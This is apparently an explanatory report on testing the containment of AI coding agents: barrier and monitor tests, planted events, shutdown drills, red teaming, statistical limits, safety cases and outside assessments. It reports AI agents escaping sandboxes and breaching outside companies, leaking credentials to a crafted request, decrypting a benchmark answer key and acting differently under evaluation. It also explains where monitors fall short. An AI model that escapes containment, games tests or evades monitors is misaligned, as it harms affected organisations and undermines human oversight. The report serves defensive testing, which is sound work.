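| 2. Each barrier | Tries a forbidden action at every barrier | Every barrier stops its action, and separately collected evidence confirms this |
| 3. Missing barriers | Switches off one barrier at a time and repeats the forbidden actions | Another barrier stops each action, and staff get an alarm about the missing one within five minutes† |
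| 4. Monitor | Plants 200† harmless events among 10,000 ordinary commands | The monitor flags at least 90%† of the planted events in time, and at most 0.5%† of the ordinary commands |
| 5. Response | Stages an incident without warning | All related work stops within 31 minutes† of the alarm, or 16† if nobody answers |

The 31 minutes allow 30 for a decision and one for the shutdown. The 16 minutes allow 15 before the protocol automatically stops the agents and one for the shutdown.

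Each stage depends on the earlier ones. If a firewall has the wrong settings, for example, stage 3 tests a different system from the one the team plans to use. After repairing a fault, the team should go back to the earliest stage that the repair could affect.

The team should also write down the pass criteria before it sees any results. Otherwise, if it measures 84% recall just before a launch, it can easily persuade itself that 80% was always enough. It should also pass or fail each stage separately. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026), which proposes a programme of containment experiments but has no results so far, suggests scoring a whole system by its weakest layer. If five layers score 0.95 and the sixth scores 0.2, the average is 0.825, even though an agent needs to defeat only the sixth layer.

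### Checking what is really connected

In Anthropic's four incidents, the models' instructions said the system had no internet access, but it did. Raftari describes a similar case at Google. In May 2026, the outside evaluator Irregular tested Google's Gemini in an environment that both companies believed was closed. The environment had an unintended internet connection, and Gemini got into the systems of three real organisations. Google says the model stopped in all three cases, but only after it had gained access. These details come from press reports and Google's statements to journalists, so they are less certain than those of the OpenAI case.

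Babcock and colleagues warned in 2016 that even an air gap can fail because developers create unintended connections to work around technical problems.

Reading the settings is therefore not enough. In stage 1, a small program inside the sandbox lists the destinations it can reach, the credentials it can find and the folders it can change. The team compares this list with the protocol. Raftari recommends measuring connections before and during every run, because a route can open while an agent is working.

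The check should also cover the agent's task. In the Google case and one of Anthropic's, a fictional target had the same name as a real company, so Raftari recommends searching for such clashes in advance. The bug-repairing agent has no targets to attack, but its test data might contain an invented customer whose web address belongs to a real business. If a repair sends that customer a test message, the business could receive it.

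### Lu's independent verifier

In stage 2, the team needs evidence that a barrier worked. The barrier's own log is a poor source because a faulty firewall, for example, might let a connection through and record it as blocked. Lu therefore proposes an independent verifier, a component that uses test evidence to decide whether the barrier enforced its restriction.

To test the rule that the sandbox may not connect to the public internet, for example, the team first records the firewall's configuration and defines what counts as success. It then sends a test connection from the sandbox towards a public address. A sensor that the firewall does not control records the traffic outside the firewall, and the verifier searches this recording for the test connection. The system stores the configuration, the recording and the verdict for people to review. Neither the agents nor the firewall may alter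 the recording or the definition of success.

If the connection is missing from the recording, the firewall may have blocked it, or the sensor may have been off. The team can distinguish these cases by sending a permitted connection along with the forbidden one. A second sensor, between the sandbox and the firewall, confirms that both connections left the sandbox.

| Permitted connection arrives | Forbidden connection arrives | Conclusion |
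|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The firewall blocked the forbidden connection |
| Yes | Yes | The restriction failed |
| No | No | The test is invalid, because the line or the far sensor may be dead |
| No | Yes | The restriction failed, and the firewall also blocks legitimate work |

The verifier can be a simple program even if the agent is very capable, because it only has to find two labelled connections in a recording. But it checks only whether a restriction took effect, and the restriction may be inadequate. When files leaked from Claude Cowork through a permitted address, the egress control was enforcing its rule correctly, so a verifier would have passed it. Finding a bad rule takes a red team that tries to cause harm without breaking any rules.

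### Switching off one barrier at a time

When all the barriers are on, the first one usually stops a forbidden action, so the others could be broken without anyone noticing. In stage 3, the team therefore switches off one barrier at a time, repeating all the forbidden actions for each.

Suppose the protocol has six barriers: file permissions, the virtual machine, two firewalls, short-lived credentials and the person who merges repairs. A team that tries 12 forbidden actions with each barrier removed in turn needs 72 tests. Removing every pair would take another 180, and covering all combinations of working and missing barriers would take 768 in total. The 72 tests are enough to find any of the 12 actions that only one barrier stops.

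Testing the bug-repairing agent's protocol would reveal at least one barrier whose failure the others don't cover. With the sandbox's firewall off, the outer firewall should still block a connection to an unknown server. But if the reviewer approves everything, a repair with a security hole goes into the company's program, because none of the other five barriers checks the quality of the code. The company could add a program that scans repairs for known kinds of security hole, or accept the risk and record that decision. It has already limited the risk by keeping the agent away from login and payment code.

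The team should disable or corrupt whatever the barriers share, because removing one barrier at a time will not reveal two that fail together. For example, if two firewalls take their rules from one settings file, the tests should include a wrong entry in that file.

The pass criterion also requires an alarm about the missing barrier. Without the alarm, the barrier could stay off for months until a second one fails, because its absence does no visible harm while the others hold.

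Raftari also proposes experiments that add protective layers instead of removing them. They would start with a basic container, a written statement of the agent's limits, a package proxy and ordinary logs. Researchers would then add layers, first individually and then cumulatively, to measure what each contributes. Adding and removing layers can give different results. If two firewalls block exactly the same connections, removing either one changes nothing, so a team that only removed layers might conclude that it needs neither. Adding the first firewall to the basic container would show how much the pair contributes.

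### Planting harmless events

A team can't calculate a monitor's recall directly from live traffic, because it doesn't know how many harmful actions the monitor missed. It can instead estimate recall by planting a known number of harmless events that look harmful and counting how many the monitor flags. For the bug-repairing agent, a script might insert a command that opens a file of fake passwords, copies invented customer data to a server the company owns, or deletes a branch from a disposable repository.

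Suppose the team plants 200 events and the monitor flags 176, which is 88%. Twelve of those flags come after the data would have left the company. That leaves 164 timely flags, or 82%, so the monitor fails the 90% criterion.

The monitor also flags 43 of the 10,000 ordinary commands. Reviewers have to examine these to determine how many are false alarms, and they find that three are real problems that nobody had planted. If all the unflagged commands are harmless, the monitor raised 40 false alarms on 9,997 harmless commands, a rate of 0.4%, which passes this part of the test.

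These numbers are useful only if the planted events resemble the harm the company fears. Apollo Research starts with records of real coding-agent sessions and inserts failures from a library of more than 40 types. This produces a large set of examples whose correct labels are approximately known.

Labelling a test set for monitors can become circular, because if one monitor could label every example correctly, there would be little reason to test another. Apollo Research gives the labelling monitor information that the monitor under test won't have, such as the attack strategy used to create an example. Labelling can also use far more time and computing power per example than a monitor in deployment could, for instance by combining several monitors or using tools to check individual claims.

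It also helps to pair each planted event with a harmless version. If one session contains an unauthorised deletion, another should contain the same command with the user's clear permission. A monitor that flags every deletion would catch all the unauthorised ones, but it would flag the authorised ones too. If the test included only unauthorised deletions, the team might wrongly conclude that the monitor can recognise harm.

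No established test exists for the company to adopt. NIST (2026) says that best practices and validated methods for monitoring AI systems after deployment are at an early stage.

Planted events can also test the people who approve an agent's work. Raftari suggests inserting prohibited or ambiguous proposals among ordinary ones and measuring how often reviewers correctly reject them, how long reviewers take, and how much work the reviews involve. Planting a few bad repairs would help the company tell whether a high approval rate reflects carelessness. The company would need a way to keep these repairs from being merged if the reviewer missed them.

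### Measuring the time to shutdown

A planted event has a known starting time, so the team can use it to time the whole response. The timing should run until the last related process stops, because work may continue after an engineer presses the stop button.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10:00 | The planted action begins |
| 02:10:20 | The monitor flags it |
| 02:11:00 | The on-call engineer's phone rings |
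| 02:15:00 | The engineer answers |
| 02:29:00 | The engineer decides to stop the run |
| 02:31:00 | The last related process ends |

In this invented example, the response finishes 20 minutes and 40 seconds after the alarm, within the 31-minute limit. A faster monitor could save at most 20 seconds, while clearer rules about when to stop might save most of the 14 minutes spent deciding.

The team should judge the response by its slowest result. If nine tests take ten minutes each and the tenth takes three hours, the average is 27 minutes, which is below the limit even though an agent had three hours to work in one test.

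Frequent tests can make staff less careful. An engineer who has answered ten planted alarms may assume that the eleventh is planted too. OpenAI's staff similarly explained away the alarm of 27 June. Keeping the list of planted events sealed until the engineer has paused the run can reduce this danger.

### Replaying the July incident

A team can also test its current monitor on records of past incidents to see what it would have flagged. OpenAI did this after the July incident, and in preliminary experiments its automatic command reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested.

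OpenAI also reports that the filters on its commercial products would have flagged the models' high-risk evaluation outputs as unsafe. This result is less useful because those filters had to be off for the test to work.

OpenAI has since deployed monitoring of written reasoning. Its strongest claim is that, by its own estimate, this monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

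The breach of Hugging Face began on 11 July, so the alert would have come on 10 July or earlier. That may have been too late to prevent the escape from OpenAI's network, because agents had been reaching the public internet since the first minutes of 8 July. But it would have left plenty of time to protect Hugging Face. Even if staff had taken five and a half hours to begin stopping the evaluation, as they did on 19 July, they would have started more than 18 hours before the breach.

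A replay cannot recreate the decision to stop, however, because everyone involved now knows how the incident ended.

Replays also can't show how agents would have responded to being blocked, because no reviewer interrupted the agents in the records. If the reviewer had blocked one route, an agent might have given up or tried another that the reviewer would have missed. To find out, a team has to run live agents with the reviewer switched on, inside containment that doesn't depend on the reviewer.

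OpenAI claims that its monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but it doesn't give a false-alarm rate. A monitor that paged the team every hour would have done the same. To measure the rate, the company would need to run the same version of the monitor on weeks of ordinary work and count how often it pages the team.

### The advantage of hindsight

A monitor usually does better on an incident that its designers have studied, because they know which phrases appeared in the agents' reasoning and which actions mattered, and can adjust the monitor until it catches them. This is a good way to prevent a repetition, but it exaggerates how well the monitor would have done at the time. OpenAI says that when it reviewed old training and evaluation records, it used hindsight to improve recall of the kinds of behaviour seen in the July incident. If the deployed monitor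 benefited from the same work, "more than a day" is an optimistic estimate of the warning it would give of an unfamiliar attack.

Choosing among many versions of a monitor can have the same effect, even if none of them is tailored to the incident. Suppose a team writes 20 sets of instructions for a monitor and tests each on 50 harmful actions from an old incident. Each version has a true recall of 80% and makes mistakes independently of the others. A version catches 40 of the 50 actions on average, but the best of the 20 will typically catch about 45 by chance. The team will then report 90% recall for a monitor that will catch, on average, 80% of the next 50 actions.

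The usual remedy is to tune the monitor on some records and test it on separate ones. For agents, the team should keep all the records from one incident on the same side of that split. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared instructions, so a monitor tuned on half of them and tested on the other half would see many of the same plans and phrases in both. An incident at another organisation would be a harder and more informative test.

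An even better method is to freeze the monitor and test it on events that happen afterwards. The bug-repairing team could freeze its monitor's settings on the first of the month and ask a colleague who didn't help design it to invent new events to plant over the following weeks. If recall falls from 90% on the old events to 70% on the new ones, 70% is the better estimate of the monitor's future recall.

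### Rehearsing the whole response

The easiest rehearsal to run is a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an imaginary incident. SecurityWeek reports on one that CISA held in 2024 with more than 50 AI experts from government and industry. Its aims included assessing the participants' response procedures and finding opportunities to share information about incidents. A discussion like this can reveal that two managers each believe the other has the authority to stop a run, but not that the shutdown tool has a bug. Stage 5 therefore involves stopping agents while they are working, still on the test copy.

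NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. A drill for the bug-repairing agent might begin at 6 p.m. on a Friday with an unexplained connection from one sandbox. In this scenario, the agent has already scheduled a job on a shared test server, so the on-call engineer has to stop the agent and find the job, then tell the right people what happened.

The scenario should include a plausible innocent explanation for the alarm. For example, the connection might come from a machine that a colleague is known to be testing. A drill with only obvious emergencies shows whether staff are able to stop an agent, but not whether they would stop it when the alarm could be harmless. The engineer passes this part by finding out what caused the connection before letting the run continue, or by pausing the run if the cause is still unclear after 30 minutes.

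The drill should also cover the restart. Raftari argues that work should resume only when the team has fixed the cause of an incident and a supervised attack has confirmed the repair. Blocking the last route an agent used does not meet that standard, as OpenAI found after its restart in July. The drill could include a restart request that explains how engineers closed one route but not why the agent was looking for it. The two people who approve restarts should refuse that request.

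### The request that succeeded in 24 of 25 trials

The five stages test for failures the team has already imagined, and red teams look for other failures, including those started by a person.

Anthropic's February 2026 exercise was an attack of this kind. The researcher emailed an employee what looked like an ordinary request for help, with the instructions for Claude Code attached. The model sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 trials.

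Claude's good results on the Gray Swan benchmark do not cover this case, because a model that can learn to distrust text from strangers is still trained to follow the user's wishes. Anthropic's engineers think a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same thing.

An attacker's ability to keep rewording a request is a strong argument for limits outside the model, because whether a model complies depends on how it interprets the request. If better training made the model refuse an attacker's requests 90% of the time, an attacker with ten independent attempts would still have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A correctly configured firewall that blocks the outside address stops every attempt to send data there, however the request is worded, and denying the agent access to the credentials file prevents it from sending the file's contents.

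The 25 trials repeated a single set of instructions, so they don't show the success rate for harmful requests in general. They also didn't measure how well the outside limits work. The bug-repairing team could test those limits by turning on the firewalls and file restrictions, then giving its agent similar instructions and fake credentials. The protocol would pass if no credentials reached the outside server, even if the agent tried to send them every time. Raftari likewise argues that containment tests should be judged by whether harmful effects stay limited, not by whether the model behaves politely.

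A model's own behaviour is still worth testing. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic checks before deployment whether new Claude models stay inside deliberately weakened sandboxes.

### A person in the AI's position

In 2016, Babcock and colleagues proposed testing a container by putting a security researcher in the position an AI would occupy and seeing what the researcher could do. A team can do this before it puts a capable model inside. For the bug-repairing agent, the researcher would get a bug report, the invented code and the agent's tools and credentials, but no other access. The researcher might try to get a fake password out of the sandbox or leave a file for the next run to find.

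Testing a dangerous AI system can itself be dangerous. Having human researchers try to escape the containment in place of the AI partly avoids this problem, because a researcher who gets out will stop and explain how. Researchers can also report weaknesses that didn't quite lead to an escape, whereas finding these in an agent's record might take long analysis.

A person testing a container cannot try as many things as agents do. At one command a minute for eight hours a day, a researcher would need about 21 working days to issue the 10,000 commands that the company's agents issue in one day. It is even harder for one person to imitate thousands of agents sharing discoveries, as at OpenAI. A container clearly needs work if a skilled researcher escapes in an afternoon, but a capable model might still escape even if the researcher fails after a week.

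Red teams should spend most of their time on the parts the company built itself, since those were the parts that failed at Anthropic. In the bug-repairing agent's protocol, these parts are the program that assigns tasks, the shutdown controller and the scripts that copy packages to the server.

### Repeating the tests after every change

A human red team tests the system as it is at the time of its visit. OpenAI warns that production environments change quickly and that gaps can come from human error, from several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks, or from an engineer who doesn't realise that a change affects security. If a red team visits every 90 days and a gap appears at a random time, it will stay open for an average of 45 days before the next visit. An automated test run after every change could find the gap within minutes, if it covers that kind of gap.

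Human and automated testing work best together. When a person finds a new weakness, the team can write an automated test for it, so nobody has to find it again by hand. This frees people to look for weaknesses that no test covers yet.

AI red teams can invent new attacks, like human testers, and run continuously, like fixed tests. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to test its research environments regularly. It ran the first assessments through its existing red-team process and is working towards more autonomous and continuous attacks. It is also adding automated probers, which are programs that regularly check whether controls still work.

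An AI red team can itself cause an incident, since its job is to break through barriers. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore advise using AI systems as attackers only where actions outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems. A red-team agent needs its own containment, which should not depend on the barriers it is attacking. If the agent and the monitor use the same model, the agent may also overlook the same kinds of harm that the monitor does.

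Changes can also come from outside the company. Anthropic points out that a tool hosted by someone else can start behaving differently after a customer has approved it. It recommends testing unreviewed tools on fake data first, in an environment where a malicious tool could do little damage. If the bug-repairing agent used a hosted tool to search documentation, the team's own change records wouldn't show when that tool had changed, so the team would have to repeat the test on a schedule.

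Some changes require only part of the sequence. A new version of the package server requires stages 1 to 3. A new model requires stage 4 and a fresh red-team attack, because the model may issue commands that look different to the monitor and may find routes that the old model missed. A new on-call rota requires stage 5. Lu suggests that teams with shared infrastructure could also reuse one another's test results and check only what differs in their own setup, but researchers have yet to work out when an old result remains valid.

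However, someone can misjudge what a change affects, so the quick tests should also run every night. At ten seconds each, the 72 tests with missing barriers would take 12 minutes on the test copy. The team would then find out by morning if two changes that each looked harmless had together opened a way out.

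## What can a test result prove?

If the bug-repairing agent's 72 nightly tests all pass every night for a year, the team will have 26,280 clean results. How much these prove depends on how many count as separate trials and how closely the tests resemble what the agent and its attackers will do in practice.

### The limit after zero failures

Suppose a team runs *n* trials, and each has the same unknown chance *p* of ending in a failure, such as a leaked password. Suppose also that the trials are independent. A single trial is clean with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all of them are clean is

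(1 − p)ⁿ.

The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. For large n it is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table applies it to an agent that makes 200 repairs a day.

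| Clean repairs | Time needed | Upper limit | Failures the limit still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | A day and a half | About 1% | Two a day |
| 3,000 | 15 days | About 0.1% | One every five days |
| 30,000 | 150 days | About 0.01%, or one in 10,000 | One every 50 days |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. A clean record would have been unlikely if the rate were above the limit, but this does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below it. That chance also depends on what the team had reason to believe beforehand. If one of the 300 repairs had failed, the limit would be about 1.6% instead of 1%.

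Testing alone cannot practically establish very low limits on risk. The company whose agents take a million actions a day needed a risk of catastrophe below one in 3.5 billion per action. To support that figure, it would need to observe more than ten billion actions without a catastrophe, which would take its agents over 28 years.

Aircraft engineers met this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a common requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They calculate what an observer who starts with no knowledge of a program should expect after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another t hours is

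t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a one in ten chance of lasting another 9,000. The observer would have to watch it run without a failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before it had an even chance of lasting another billion.

An observer with good reason to trust the program could start from a more favourable belief. But if the goal is a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, nearly all the final confidence comes from that starting belief. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but also states that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

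### Independent and representative trials

The formula would turn the year of nightly tests into an upper limit of about one in 8,800. But the tests repeat the same 12 forbidden actions with the same six barriers removed. If a firewall's rules haven't changed since Monday, it will block the same connection on Tuesday. Repeating the tests is useful for showing that nothing has broken, but it adds almost nothing to what the first 72 tests showed about other actions.

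The trials also have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in. The same operating system can fail often at one site and rarely at another. To predict failures in use, testers need each kind of input to occur about as often in the test as it will in practice.

Even a representative sample can contain too few of the cases that matter. Suppose 2% of the company's bug reports come from strangers, who are most likely to plant instructions. A random sample of 300 reports would include about six from strangers. If all 300 results are clean, the upper limit is 1% for reports overall but 39% for strangers' reports, because so few of them were tested. The team should therefore test many more strangers' reports and calculate a separate limit for them.

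Engineers can sometimes avoid this much testing by choosing extreme cases. A bridge that carries 40 tonnes will also carry 20, so a single test with a heavy load is good evidence about lighter ones. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software lacks this continuity, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable stress. An agent that resists an elaborate attack may still obey a simple one. In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, an attack succeeded with an ordinary-looking request.

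An attacker makes the problem worse by searching for dangerous inputs, because the statistical argument holds only if they turn up by chance. If one bug report in 10,000 would make the agent leak a password, ordinary users might not submit one for months, but an attacker who finds one can submit it every day.

### One attempt or a hundred

On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers' success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 rose from roughly 0.1% on one attempt to 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. If every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be

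1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%.

The measured figure is lower, even though adapting should help the attacker. Rounding is one possible reason. A true rate of 0.06% per attempt could be reported as "roughly 0.1%" and would give 5.8% after 100 attempts.

Some situations are also much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks can succeed in only one situation in ten, where each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The average for a single attempt is still 0.1%. After 100 attempts in each situation, the attacker succeeds in 63% of the vulnerable situations, or 6.3% of all situations. Adaptation raises this figure and variation in difficulty lowers it, so the two published numbers are not enough to measure either effect.

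The difference becomes important when an attacker has more attempts than the testers did:

| Attempts | Every situation equally vulnerable | One situation in ten vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |

The figures in both columns exclude the effect of attackers adapting. They are fairly close at 100 attempts but very far apart at 1,000, so a team can't safely extend a result from a short series of attacks to a long one. A company whose agent reads thousands of outside documents needs either a test with thousands of attempts or a barrier that works even if an attack succeeds.

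Single attempts can also be falsely reassuring. If the true success rate is 0.1%, there is a 74% chance that 300 separate attempts will all fail. A team could easily get a clean result and later lose its data to an attacker who tried a hundred times.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Anthropic has seen a Claude model identify, unprompted, the benchmark it was taking and then decrypt the answer key.

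Suppose a model recognises 80% of trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Of 300 clean trials, only 60 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, so the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour rises from 1% to about 4.9%. In practice, nobody knows what share of trials a model recognises. Its written reasoning may not mention its suspicion of being tested, as Anthropic found when it translated the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6.

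METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), written in February about the same model, warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's results and noted that the tests had missed some misbehaviour. In the March version, METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusions if the model had not been deployed for several weeks without incident. Ordinary use is good evidence here because it doesn't look like a test, but it exposes real people to any behaviour the tests missed.

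Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse. The models in Anthropic's hacking incidents often wrote that they were in a simulation while they attacked real companies. A model that is reckless in artificial settings might take more care in a real one, or it might mistake the real setting for a simulation, as those models did.

This problem affects tests of containment less. When a script sends a forbidden connection to a firewall, the result does not depend on what the model believes. But when the model itself acts as the attacker and holds back, the container will seem stronger than it is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses catastrophic risks from the company's models, lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and might recognise tests more often.

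Training can make test results ambiguous even without deliberate deception. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the published alignment tests. A rising score could mean that a model behaves better in general, or only in situations that resemble the test.

### Changes after the test

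A test result applies to the version of the system that was tested. If the bug-repairing team changes its model, settings or tools once a week and restarts its count of clean repairs after each change, the count cannot exceed 1,400, however many years the team runs the agent. The best limit it can reach is therefore about 0.21%, or one in 470.

Discarding all earlier test results after a change is often too strict, since renaming a folder, for example, is unlikely to affect a firewall. But keeping the old results assumes that the change made no difference, and the team needs a reason to believe that. Repairs deserve particular suspicion. Littlewood and Strigini observe that most statistical models of software testing assume every repair works, but a bad repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could be than the original. The only way they see to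 gain confidence in a repair is to run the program for a long time afterwards without the repair causing a failure.

Repeated testing can also produce a clean record by luck. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% and a team's repairs don't lower it. A batch of 300 trials has about a 5% chance of showing no failures. If the team runs up to ten batches, making repairs after each one that shows a failure, it has a 40% chance of getting a clean one. Anyone who sees only that batch will be misled, so the team should publish the number of batches it ran.

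### Attacks nobody tried

Testing finds the common faults early, so a later run without failures is easy to misread. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military-style command and control system that had run for 6,380 units of time by its 40th failure. They estimated it would run for another 289 on average before failing again. By its 130th failure, it had run for 74,364, and the estimate was 1,054. Nearly 12 times as much testing had raised the estimate less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

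A red team's results probably follow a similar pattern. The team might find an open connection on the first morning, a badly written script in the first week, and then nothing for a month. That month shows that the remaining weaknesses are hard for this team to find with these methods. It is much weaker evidence about what a model with different abilities could find, or about a kind of attack that nobody on the team has considered.

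No formula gives an upper limit for attacks outside the test, because the team has not sampled them. But the team can look for signs of how much it is missing. If a newcomer finds a serious weakness within days, the team's earlier failure to find one was weak evidence that the system was secure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about.

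A gap in a safeguard can last a long time when nobody checks the right place. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse, and that it revised its earlier assessment of that risk to be less favourable as a result.

A mathematical proof can cover every case of a certain kind, including cases nobody has imagined. For example, it could show that a firewall's rules never permit a connection to an unlisted address. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the real product. The proof would still be correct if an engineer had connected the machine to a second network that bypassed the firewall.

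### A safety case for the coding agent

No single test is enough, so a team has to explain how its evidence fits together. It can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some regulators and buyers ask for a safety case instead of prescribing how to build the system. Britain's Ministry of Defence, for example, has asked contractors to justify the reliability of their software this way.

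For the bug-repairing agent, the main claim might be that, for the next three months, with this model and these settings, the agent is very unlikely to leak a large part of the company's private code. This claim specifies the harm, the system and the period, whereas "the agent is secure" would be too vague to test. The table divides the main claim into smaller ones.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Main doubt |
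|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot send code to an unlisted address | Two firewalls outside its control block such connections | Test connections at each firewall, with separate sensors recording the traffic | Both firewalls may take their rules from one file |
| It can send very little through permitted addresses | The package server is offline, and each run may send at most 1 megabyte | Attempted uploads from inside the sandbox | The repair itself also leaves the sandbox |
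| People will stop a slow leak | The network monitor raises an alarm, and staff must respond within 30 minutes | Planted leaks and unannounced drills | Real leaks may look different from planted ones |
| The evidence stays valid for three months | Every change triggers new tests | The record of changes and test results | An outside tool may change without notice |

The argument column is usually the hardest to check. A reviewer can easily confirm that the firewalls blocked 12 test connections, but the claim covers every connection the agent could make. Extending the result from 12 connections to all of them assumes that the firewalls treat every unlisted address the same way. The reviewer should ask for the firewall rules and for a test of any exception in them.

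The case does not cover passwords or security holes in the agent's repairs, each of which needs a separate case with its own evidence. If the company quotes the conclusion without the words "a large part of the company's private code", it will be claiming more than it has shown.

Several kinds of weak evidence can support a claim better than one kind alone, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that people tend to combine them informally and expect too much from the result. In their example, a development method has succeeded in all n previous uses. For someone who started with no opinion about the method, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a company's container design has held in ten earlier projects, the expected chance that it holds in the next is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance of failure. A long test of the new container without failures then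 improves the estimate, but not dramatically.

### Anthropic's case and METR's review

Anthropic's August report, which is 186 pages long according to ai.rud.is, makes a safety case on a much larger scale. The part on misalignment has eight numbered claims. Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across most situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe caused by milder or rarer problems. If a model were misaligned in most situations and nobody knew, Anthropic considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The case therefore depends heavily on such a model not existing, or not being capable enough to cause one.

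Anthropic gives four reasons to think no such model exists: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the training its current models received, and its alignment tests. It judges hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each reason alone, and "very unlikely" on all four together. The move to "very unlikely" is weaker if one cause, such as models recognising tests, could undermine several of the reasons at once.

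In October, METR published its assessment of this part, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers tended to agree that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

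A reviewer can agree that a model poses little risk because its abilities are limited, and still find the report inadequate or the safeguards weak. That judgement has to be made again for every model, because a more capable one could be dangerous behind the same safeguards, and the necessary measurements are getting harder. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, although it still saw the model misread subtle instructions. METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone.

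Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Both ratings concern catastrophes, so a low rating is consistent with Claude Mythos 5 having published a malicious software package during a test. A company also cannot use the rating to estimate how often a coding agent will delete the wrong branch.

### What outside assessors can examine

A developer knows its own system best but has the most to gain from a favourable result, while outsiders have less to gain but often see only what the developer shows them. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a year earlier, also drew on written answers and interviews with staff.

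Most outside evaluations have been even narrower. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators typically test a model through an API, a connection for sending it requests and reading its replies. Evaluators can use this to measure what the model can do, but not whether the developer's staff respond to alarms or its firewalls work. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1, it had API access for ten business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

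Charnock and colleagues recommend embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get access to internal systems, staff and documents much as employees do, usually in the developer's offices. Nuclear power, banking and meat production already have on-site inspections. Under the proposal, assessors of AI companies would cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on those agents, and the models' alignment. They would work continuously and publish detailed findings at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information from the findings but not criticism, and serious unresolved problems would go to its board.

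Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Three weeks later, METR published the results in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerned the danger that AI could speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

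The public can check little of the reasoning behind this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose which important evidence was missing. METR also said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The table compares METR's access and the limits on its work at Anthropic in 2026.

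| Subject | What METR could examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Internal monitoring, March | Some of the live monitoring systems | One person for three weeks |
| Abilities of Mythos 5.1, September | The model through an API, and answers from Anthropic | Anthropic could edit the summary, which METR then approved |
| Misalignment, October | The internal risk report | No other evidence; Anthropic could veto publication, but removed nothing |
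| Automated AI research, November | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version |

More access let outside reviewers reach better-informed conclusions, but readers had to take more of those conclusions on trust. A detailed outside review therefore helps the public only as much as the public can rely on the reviewer.

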